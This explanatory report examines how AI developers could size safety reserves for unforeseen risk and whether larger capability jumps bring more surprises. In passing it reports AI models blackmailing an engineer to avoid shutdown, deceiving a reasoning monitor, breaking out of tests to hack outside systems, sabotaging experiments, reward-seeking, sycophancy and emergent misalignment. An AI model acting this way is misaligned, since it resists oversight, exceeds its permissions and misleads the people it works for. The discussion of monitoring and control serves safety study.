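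*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that came close to testing NASA's condition directly. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes taken harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

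But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misalignment on broader checks that the researchers had kept separate. They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations worked as well on the original test as the earlier scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader assessment.

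The narrow fix is a problem for a multiplicative rule because it lowers the assessed risk, and therefore the reserve, while leaving much of the unknown risk in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this narrow training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Developers' other safeguards also include both kinds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It said these measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". The release also came with more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. It protects against theft whatever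 the thief plans to do with the model, so it covers some misuse that nobody has imagined.

Containment, monitoring and the ability to halt a model are more general still. In August 2026 OpenAI described monitors that look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

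A month later, monitors caught the research model whose internet access led to the September pause. The model had exploited a configuration error, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI presumably hadn't known about the error, or it would have fixed it. A monitor that watches for internet access can catch a model whichever security gap it uses.

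Safeguards meant to cover many hazards can also fail across many of them. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A setup error had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. The company had not anticipated the incidents from its pre-release testing, and it thinks other gaps are likely.

Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. A filter for cyber misuse, which the tests had left out, would have blocked all three. A broader classifier for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. The cyber filter did best because the hazard was a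 cyberattack, which was already on the list of hazards. But a model whose reasoning can convince a monitor not to raise an alarm could weaken the protection against many hazards at once.

So NASA's condition holds for some AI safeguards but not others. A developer could lower its assessed risk by the same amount with either kind, and no one could tell from the figure alone which kind it had used.

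### Where each rule goes wrong

To see the effect on a reserve, suppose a model starts with 8 units of assessed risk and 8 of unknown risk. The units are again 1 in 100,000 a year, and the target is 10. The developer then halves the assessed risk, either with a general safeguard that also halves the unknown risk or with a narrow fix that doesn't change it. The last two columns show the total that would be reported under each rule.

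| Situation | Assessed risk | Unknown risk | True risk | Additive rule, reserve of 8 | Multiplicative rule, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| General safeguard | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Narrow fix | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

The additive rule correctly blocks the model with the narrow fix, but it also blocks the model with the general safeguard, which is safe enough, because it doesn't count the unknown risk that the safeguard removed. The multiplicative rule correctly approves the model with the general safeguard, but it also approves the model with the narrow fix, whose risk exceeds the target. Under the multiplicative rule, a developer also has no reason to pay for monitoring when a cheaper filter lowers the reported total just as much.

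One way to repair the multiplicative rule is to calculate the reserve before counting any single-hazard safeguards. The narrow fix would then lower assessed risk to 4 units but leave the reserve at 8, for a total of 12. The general safeguard would lower both. Somebody would have to decide which safeguards count as general, and developers would want as many as possible to qualify.

The repair doesn't help when analysts have hardly looked for hazards. Suppose a developer has four models, each with an assessed risk of 1 in a million a year, or 0.1 units. With a margin ratio of 4, each model counts as 0.5 units and the four together count as 2 units, or 2 in 100,000. With an additive reserve of 5 units, each model counts as 5.1 units and the four together count as 20.4 units, or about 2 in 10,000, which is roughly twice the target of 1 in 10,000.

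The multiplicative total is the same whether an assessed risk of 1 in a million comes from years of thorough work or from a few tests that found nothing. The NASA ratios aren't meant for assessments that knowingly leave out important risks, but a developer can also miss such risks unknowingly.

The additive total could also be wrong, because the four reserves may not cover separate dangers. If the models are close variants, and the 5 units represent the chance that they all share one fatal flaw, the developer should count that reserve once. The total would then be 5.4 units, well within the target. An additive rule has to specify whether the reserve applies to each model, each family of models or each developer.

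How much a low risk estimate means depends on how widely people searched for failures. After Anthropic had made substantial progress on the blackmail problem, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and found four more kinds of failure in simulated deployments, including covert sabotage and helping users commit fraud. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an AI experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the twelve models tested never did. Lynch and colleagues caution that a low rate may only mean they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would make that model fail, since they had developed it on a few models. Someone who had tested only for blackmail might have assessed the risk as close to zero, and a reserve set as a multiple of that estimate would also have been close to zero.

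A search that succeeds causes the opposite problem. Say a model has 1 unit of assessed risk and 4 of unknown risk, and analysts discover a hazard worth 2 units. Assessed risk rises to 3 and unknown risk falls to 2, while true risk is still 5. With a constant ratio of 4, the reserve rises from 4 units to 12, and the rule blocks a model that it would have approved before the discovery, so a developer would be better off not looking for hazards. Under an additive rule, the decision-maker can move 2 units from the reserve to an allocation for the new hazard.

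Fixing hazards can lower both assessed and unknown risk, but finding them raises assessed risk and lowers unknown risk. AI developers are doing a lot of both, so the ratio of unknown to assessed risk is unlikely to stay constant for long.

### Multipliers in toxicology and insurance

Toxicologists usually use proportional safety margins. To set a safe daily dose of a chemical, they often start with the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A harmless dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats becomes a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for people. If important studies are missing, they can divide again, often by up to 10.

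That last factor makes the margin bigger when people have tested less, which a constant ratio for AI doesn't do. Toxicologists also don't treat a clean result as proof of zero risk. If no dose harms the animals, they start the calculation from the highest dose given.

AI analysts could do something similar. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, analysts would use a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of zero, so they would still hold a reserve. But the limit applies only to the kind of failure they tested for, so 3,000 blackmail tests would not put a limit on the rate of fraud. Toxicologists' factors have the same weakness, since they mostly allow for errors in estimating harms that somebody has studied.

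Insurers have a problem closer to the AI one. They estimate future claims from past claims, which leave out events that haven't happened yet. The UK's insurance regulator prefers the term "events not in data" to "extreme events", because an event can be missing from the data without being extreme or rare. Insurers have to add an allowance for these events to their estimates. Kirk and Krvavych, of the accounting firm PwC, note that there are many ways to do this and that each insurer chooses its own.

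Kirk and Krvavych describe a method that the insurance market Lloyd's recommended in 2011. It treats the data as showing only part of the full range of outcomes and scales the estimate up to allow for the rest. The common shortcuts assume that the amounts are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the data cover the lowest share p of outcomes, the multiplier is

uplift = p / Φ(z − σ)

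Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point on that curve with share p below it. If the data cover 98% of outcomes, the uplift is about 4% when σ is 0.5 and 15% when σ is 1. The right multiplier depends on how widely losses vary and on a guess about how much of the range is missing from the data.

An insurer can also add a fixed amount. It might imagine a new wave of claims like those over asbestos, with a 1% chance of costing £50 million, and add £500,000 whether its existing estimate was £10 million or £100 million. This suits dangers that have little to do with the insurer's ordinary claims, but it only covers those that someone has thought of.

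The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Technical provisions and internal models for general insurers* (2014) says that firms must allow for such events, but that a simple percentage uplift without justification is not adequate. The same objection applies to an AI developer that takes a margin ratio of 4 from the space shuttle without explaining why its own assessment misses a similar share of the risk.

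### A floor with a multiplier above it

A mixed rule could set the reserve at a minimum amount, F, or at assessed risk times a margin ratio, whichever is larger:

U = max(F, mr)

With a floor of 1 unit and a ratio of 4, the floor applies when assessed risk is below 0.25 units, and the multiplier applies above that. The next table shows the results of the three rules for models that each have an assessed risk of 0.1 units and share a target of 10.

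| Rule | Each model counts as | Four models count as | Most models within the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, m = 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Additive, reserve of 5 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 1 |
| Mixed, floor of 1 and m = 4 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 9 |

This floor makes no difference when the whole target applies to a single model, because a model with so little assessed risk passes anyway. It matters when several models or developers share the target, because each uses up part of it even after a clean assessment. A developer that replaces a model with an update should count only the one still in use, because otherwise a series of harmless updates would use up the target.

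The record of similar systems can help set the floor. Everett and Dezfuli note that the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically fallen no lower than about 1 in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than 1 in 500. If analysts assess a new rocket's risk at 1 in 10,000, a margin ratio of 4 gives a total of 1 in 2,000. A floor based on experience would raise that total to about 1 in 500.

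AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so the floor would have to come from judgement. A decision-maker could base it on the chance of having missed a dangerous ability, as in the previous section. The 10% chance used there would give a floor of 10 units, the entire target, while a 1% chance would give 1 unit. Nobody has measured this chance, so whether any model could pass would depend on which estimate the decision-maker chose.

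The floor shouldn't depend on assessed risk, but it could still fall when a developer shows that its general safeguards catch unexpected problems. Anthropic's review of its incidents is a start, though it covered only three cases and the company already knew what had happened in them. Outsiders could run a harder test by planting faults without telling the people who run the monitors. OpenAI already has teams of its models try to escape from its isolated environments. Catching nine out of ten planted faults would justify lowering the floor, but by less than nine-tenths, because somebody had to think of each planted fault.

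## Do larger jumps bring more unforeseen hazards?

A reserve should grow with the capability jump only if larger jumps bring more danger nobody has planned for. Much of the alarming news about powerful new models is about dangers their developers were already watching.

### Which surprises draw on the reserve

When a model reaches a danger level that its developer defined in advance, in a hazard class the developer already tests for, assessed risk rises and that class's allocation should cover the increase. The reserve is for danger that was missing from the assessment. This can be a known class of harm that arises by a route nobody had identified or taken seriously, or a class of harm that nobody had listed.

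OpenAI's Astra reached a danger level the company had expected. OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, the level below. In August it warned that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

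OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model to trigger the company's tougher safeguards.

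Astra was a large jump in a dangerous ability, but OpenAI had named the danger 16 months earlier and decided what it would require. Increasing the reserve for unknown hazards because of Astra would count the same danger twice.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI already tracked cyberattacks as a hazard class, but this attack came by an unexpected route, the company's own test of that hazard. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and didn't monitor every other run in which models used tools.

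Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. As with the shuttle's seals and foam, people had seen signs of the danger and underestimated it. Astra, the model that crossed the Critical threshold, had no part in the incident.

The break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's security tests were also surprise routes, because a setup error gave the models internet access. No incident from 2026 is clearly a new class of harm. That may mean developers' lists are good, but it also depends on how broadly they define the classes. "Misalignment" covers almost anything a model might do wrong, so a developer that lists it will rarely meet a new class of bad behaviour. Anthropic's eight pathways are much narrower, and an agent that attacks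 an outside company while trying to do well on a test doesn't fit any of them closely. thezvi similarly criticises Anthropic's analysis for concentrating on intentional harm, when most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of something else the agents were doing.

In April, Anthropic was more modest about its list of risk pathways. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed its new model Claude Mythos Preview, the company said it didn't believe anyone deeply understood the full range of such risks. It claimed only that the vast majority of the risk was covered by its six pathways and others with similar causes that similar safeguards would address. This allows for unforeseen pathways as long as the existing safeguards work on them. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) revised the document to clarify that some of its statements about future risk applied only to failures like those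 it had already found in Mythos Preview.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A large jump is more likely to contain something nobody tested for if abilities appear suddenly. When abilities improve steadily, developers can foresee most dangers, even across a large jump.

Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models got almost no two- and three-digit arithmetic right, and extra training computation made little difference until the models reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Performance then rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from the smaller models.

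In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden rises came from the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

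The effect is easy to reproduce. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ, assuming the steps are independent. For a task with ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's skill at each step improves steadily, but the whole task goes from almost impossible to routine. For many dangers, all-or-nothing scoring is right. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth step may do little harm, so the danger does arrive quickly even when the skill grows smoothly.

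Schaeffer and colleagues' finding therefore helps mainly with hazards on the list. A developer worried about ten-step cyberattacks can measure the separate steps and get an early warning. It can't measure the steps of a task it hasn't thought of, so the first sign of that danger may be a model that can already complete the whole task.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run tended to either clearly succeed or clearly fail. The chance of success changed gradually with scale, but any one series of models could improve suddenly. If the same is true of frontier models, which developers can't afford to train many times, chance partly determines which release gains an ability, and two jumps of the same size could bring very different surprises.

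The clearest recent example of a large jump is Mythos Preview. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in its test scores over the previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. SiliconANGLE reported that it was the first language model that could automatically find a large number of severe software flaws, which Anthropic's earlier models couldn't do. The company's later Model 2 was a smaller step, and Axios reported only a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. This fits the idea that big jumps bring new abilities, though it compares only two models. AI companies also already tested for the ability to find software flaws, so this example is better evidence that large jumps raise assessed risk than that they raise unknown risk.

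### What earlier models show about new ones

Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) already included this evidence, and the April assessment of Mythos Preview explains the reasoning. Earlier models weren't good enough at deception to hide harmful goals reliably across a huge number of conversations. If they had consistently pursued such goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs. Nobody did, so Anthropic's training methods tend not to produce harmful goals, and a new model trained in a similar way probably doesn't have them either.

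The argument gets weaker as the jump gets larger. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview differed more from Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had from their predecessors, and gave the argument less weight for that reason. It described this adjustment for novelty only in words, without saying how large it was.

A short run of models without a hidden problem is limited evidence on its own, even if each model counts fully. It is weaker evidence after a large jump. Suppose a developer has released ten models, and none had a particular hidden problem. If each model had the same independent chance of having it, the 95% upper limit on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If a large jump means that the ten models count as only five, the limit rises to about 45%. These figures aren't estimates of Anthropic's risk, because it has other evidence, including tests of the new model itself.

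Anthropic made a similar argument in August about Mythos 5 and Model 2, and listed as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. thezvi shares that concern and expects tipping points, because a model will try a risky strategy only if it might succeed or if the model can't predict that it will fail. As models improve, they may stop making obvious mistakes and behave better for a while, then start misbehaving once they have a real chance of getting away with it. That could happen long after they gained the necessary ability.

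If thezvi is right, a hazard may not appear in the release that made it possible. A large jump could give a model the ability to deceive its monitors, but the model might not use it until a routine update a year later. People would then think the large jump was safe and attribute the hazard to the update.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) followed one such tendency, reward-seeking, in OpenAI's o3 model during training. A reward-seeking model tries to get a high score from the automated grader instead of doing what its developers want. Ordinary tests have trouble detecting this because the model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

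Researchers took copies of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained each copy further on invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another set claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave each model a task it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

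| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model had become much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence also tended to increase during training, while the models' preference between users and OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little.

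This is fairly good evidence that more training can strengthen a tendency that normal tests don't show. It also suggests that whether a change looks sudden may depend on when people test for it. A developer that released only the early and late versions would see a big difference between them, but testing the stages in between might show a gradual increase. However, the study covers only one training run, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The strength of the trend also varied across coding tests.

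### Large hazards from small changes

Højmark and colleagues also found a large effect from a much narrower change. Versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that were trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The models were the same size, so the difference came from the kind of training.

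The new foam process raised the shuttle's risk by about 80% without enabling it to do anything new, which shows that risk can grow without a jump in capability. To comply with a government directive, NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the foam, and Benjamin and colleagues report that many more pieces of debris then struck the spacecraft.

A reserve based on capability jumps can fall short when a small change adds a lot of risk. Suppose a system has a true risk of 5 units, and analysts have assessed 2 of them. If a small change raises true risk by 80%, to 9 units, and nobody updates the assessment, unknown risk rises from 3 units to 7, but the reserve stays the same.

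A well-known AI example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that several changes had each looked useful but may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

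The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a small user trial, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before, but none of the tests they used to approve releases measured it. A known problem therefore arose in an unexpected way from an incremental release. The episode shows that a harmful small update can pass a developer's tests, but the harm was far from catastrophic, so it doesn't show that small updates can cause a disaster.

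In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an AI wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the same questions, so the trained model had apparently learned something broader than how to write bad code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

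The effects of narrow training don't always spread like this. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, but small changes to its normal training process did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. That work used Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic warned that the result might not apply to Mythos Preview because it was so much more capable. thezvi describes another Anthropic experiment, in which researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase rewards. The model cheated more when a task involved anything like a grader but otherwise still seemed fairly well aligned, which surprised thezvi.

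Still, Anthropic considers alignment "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It therefore doesn't assume that its conclusions about one model apply to similar later models, and it expects to repeat the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change those conclusions. By that standard, a small capability jump alone doesn't justify a light assessment.

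Capability still matters in these cases, but the hazard often depends on the level the model has already reached. A setup error that connects a weak chatbot to the internet may do no harm, while the same error with a model that can break into computer systems can lead to an attack. Betley and colleagues similarly found that the insecure code had almost no effect on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and less capable model than GPT-4o. A minor update to a very powerful model could therefore be more dangerous than a large jump from a weak one.

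A release can also become more dangerous when more people use it. Anthropic's April assessment left out dangers from external use because only a small group of customers had access to Mythos Preview. If the company had released the same model to everyone, it would have had to consider those dangers even though the model was no more capable.

### What a fair test would need

A list of famous incidents can't show whether larger jumps are riskier, because developers make many small updates for every large jump. Suppose each small update has a 1% chance of bringing a serious surprise and each frontier release has a 20% chance. With 40 updates for every frontier release, the updates would bring twice as many surprises on average (0.4 against 0.2), even though each frontier release is 20 times as risky. A fair test has to count all updates and frontier releases, including the ones where nothing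 went wrong.

Answering this question also requires dating each hazard by the first model that had it. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that the first of the company's incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Dating the incidents by discovery would link them to the models that were new in July. Anthropic's August report also raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low", as thezvi notes, so the company now thinks it underestimated the risk from models that came before the jump to Mythos Preview.

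The number of hazards people find depends on how hard they look. By thezvi's count, Claude models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three of them, or about one in 47,000. Someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had only a 2% chance of finding any of the three. Anthropic found them because it did a much larger review after a scare at another company.

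Frontier releases usually get more attention than updates, which makes them look more hazardous. The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this can matter.

| | Frontier releases | Incremental releases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | 10 | 40 |
| Unforeseen hazards found | 10 | 10 |
| Hazards per release | 1 | 0.25 |
| Expert testing per release | 2,000 hours | 250 hours |
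| Hazards per 1,000 hours of testing | 0.5 | 1 |

The frontier models look four times as hazardous as the updates per release, but half as hazardous per hour of testing. Neither comparison is reliable, because testers find the obvious problems first and find fewer as the search goes on. A better comparison would give every model, including older ones the developer has kept, the same tests for the same number of hours. It would also have to account for how widely people used each model, since more use exposes more problems.

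Testing whether larger jumps bring more unforeseen hazards would require a list of known hazards and routes, written before each release. Without one, people could decide afterwards that they had expected a problem, or that it was a surprise. The test would also need the same measure of capability jump for every release, and a way to weigh severity so that a flattering chatbot doesn't count as much as a break-in.

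If the frontier releases in the table have a jump of 4 and the updates have a jump of 1, both bring 0.25 hazards per unit of jump. A frontier release would need a larger reserve than a single update, but four updates would bring as many hazards as one frontier release. Small steps would be safer only because people could find and fix each problem before the next step. If hazards rose faster than the size of the jump, one large step would be worse than four small ones even if people had no time to fix problems between the small steps.

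The small number of releases is another obstacle. Suppose hazards arrive independently, and frontier releases bring an average of 1 unforeseen hazard each, against 0.25 for updates. It would take about nine releases of each kind to expect a difference of two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If frontier releases bring only twice as many hazards as updates, 0.5 against 0.25, it would take about 48 of each. One developer is unlikely to have that many frontier releases for years, so several companies would have to pool their records and use the same definitions.

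Companies could begin with the models they already have. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard cybersecurity task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while the more capable Astra never did. But OpenAI already knew about the hazard and had trained Astra to stay within its limits. Running the test on older models that had no such training would give a better idea of when the tendency first appeared and whether it came with a large jump.

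## Can the size of a jump be measured before release?

If the reserve is tied to the capability jump, the jump must be measured before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the model. The main candidate measures are training compute, pretraining loss, a capability index and the length of task a model can complete. The same model can show a large jump on one measure and a small jump on another.

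### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Pretraining a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

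A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to set aside the chips. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with staff at Google DeepMind, adds that people can audit the figure afterwards and compare it across companies. Lawmakers found this measure convenient. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws in the US, the EU, the UK and China largely assumed that models would become more capable through larger pretraining runs.

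That assumption has weakened because developers now add a lot of ability after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which Epoch AI estimates took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, up from GPT-4o's 48%. Under a rule based on compute, o1 would have counted as a small update.

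Measuring compute also misses gains from distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶, so it would not have covered those models. Mehta's surge index starts from training compute and would have the same weakness.

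### Pretraining loss

To calculate pretraining loss, researchers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

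overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, 0.68 to 0.7, is at about 50%. A few percentage points of prediction can therefore separate an ordinary model from one that transforms a field, and a small error in the loss could be a large error in the jump.

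Pachocki argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a huge amount of text. If so, loss, the model's error in predicting text, measures the underlying progress. A developer can measure loss once pretraining ends, well before release, and can forecast it even earlier with formulas fitted to smaller models.

But nobody can tell from a lower loss what the model will be able to do. Du and colleagues (2024) warn that lowering the loss may bring abilities that earlier models lacked, and that nobody can predict all of these by extrapolating from those models. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

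Losses from different companies aren't comparable either, because each company tests on its own data. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measured 13 models on code from its own codebase, and some code is easier to predict than other code. Companies can also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 250. If one company's software divides the file into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200, the losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25.

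Dividing by characters would give both models 0.25 and solve the problem of units. To solve the problem of data, the companies would have to test on the same secret text and make sure no model had trained on it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, for now, outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

A reserve for one company's model needs only that company's own curve, but even that curve can mislead. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for GPT-4o dividing text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens were longer, progress in that period would look smaller than it was. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

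### Capability indexes and task length

A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI's index uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which borrows from the statistics of school exams. In its usual form, the model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers fit these values to a large table of results, so no model has to take every test. Anthropic's version, the AECI, combines internal and external tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method.

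Each test is useful only over a limited range of capability. With a = 0.2, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points better scores 88%, but one 20 points better scores only 98%. Researchers then need harder tests, and until they have them, a large jump can look small.

The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4 scores 143.1 and its update, Opus 4.1, scores 143.8, but the range of plausible values for each is more than 5 points wide, so the index can't show whether the update was an improvement. It can show larger differences, such as GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) being clearly below o3 (144 to 149).

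A reserve that grows by a fixed amount for each index point also assumes that every point adds the same amount of danger. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. The statistical model determines the spacing between points, and nobody has shown that equal spacing means equal increases in danger.

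Task length is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, checks which ones a model can complete, and fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon goes from 2 hours to 16, it has doubled three times, so the jump could count as 3.

However, the tasks are mostly in software, and the method gets harder to apply as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Testing models on long tasks is difficult partly because somebody has to pay experts to spend days on each one. If a test set has only five tasks longer than 40 hours and a model completes four of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. A 50% success rate may also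 be the wrong standard for danger, because a model that can break into a secure network one time in 20 is already a serious threat.

An index or a time horizon includes what the model gained from reinforcement learning, but the developer needs a nearly finished model to calculate either. By then, staff may already be using the model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) favours using several measures, and 凤凰网科技 reports that these could be combined with Amodei's proposal for a delay after training. During the delay, a developer wouldn't use a frontier-advancing model to build stronger AI, and testers would have time to measure the jump.

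### Four OpenAI models under two rules

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki. On 30 November, thezvi complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative to loss. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss "an excellent research tool", and listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can also easily manipulate it by changing the training so that the loss looks worse although the model is no weaker. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he believes may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some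 recent incidents.

The last drawback applies to a reserve as well as a limit. If the reserve grew only when loss fell, improving pretraining would reduce a developer's room for assessed risk, but any amount of reinforcement learning would leave it unchanged. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that a limit also gives developers an incentive to spend the time under it finding better ways to train.

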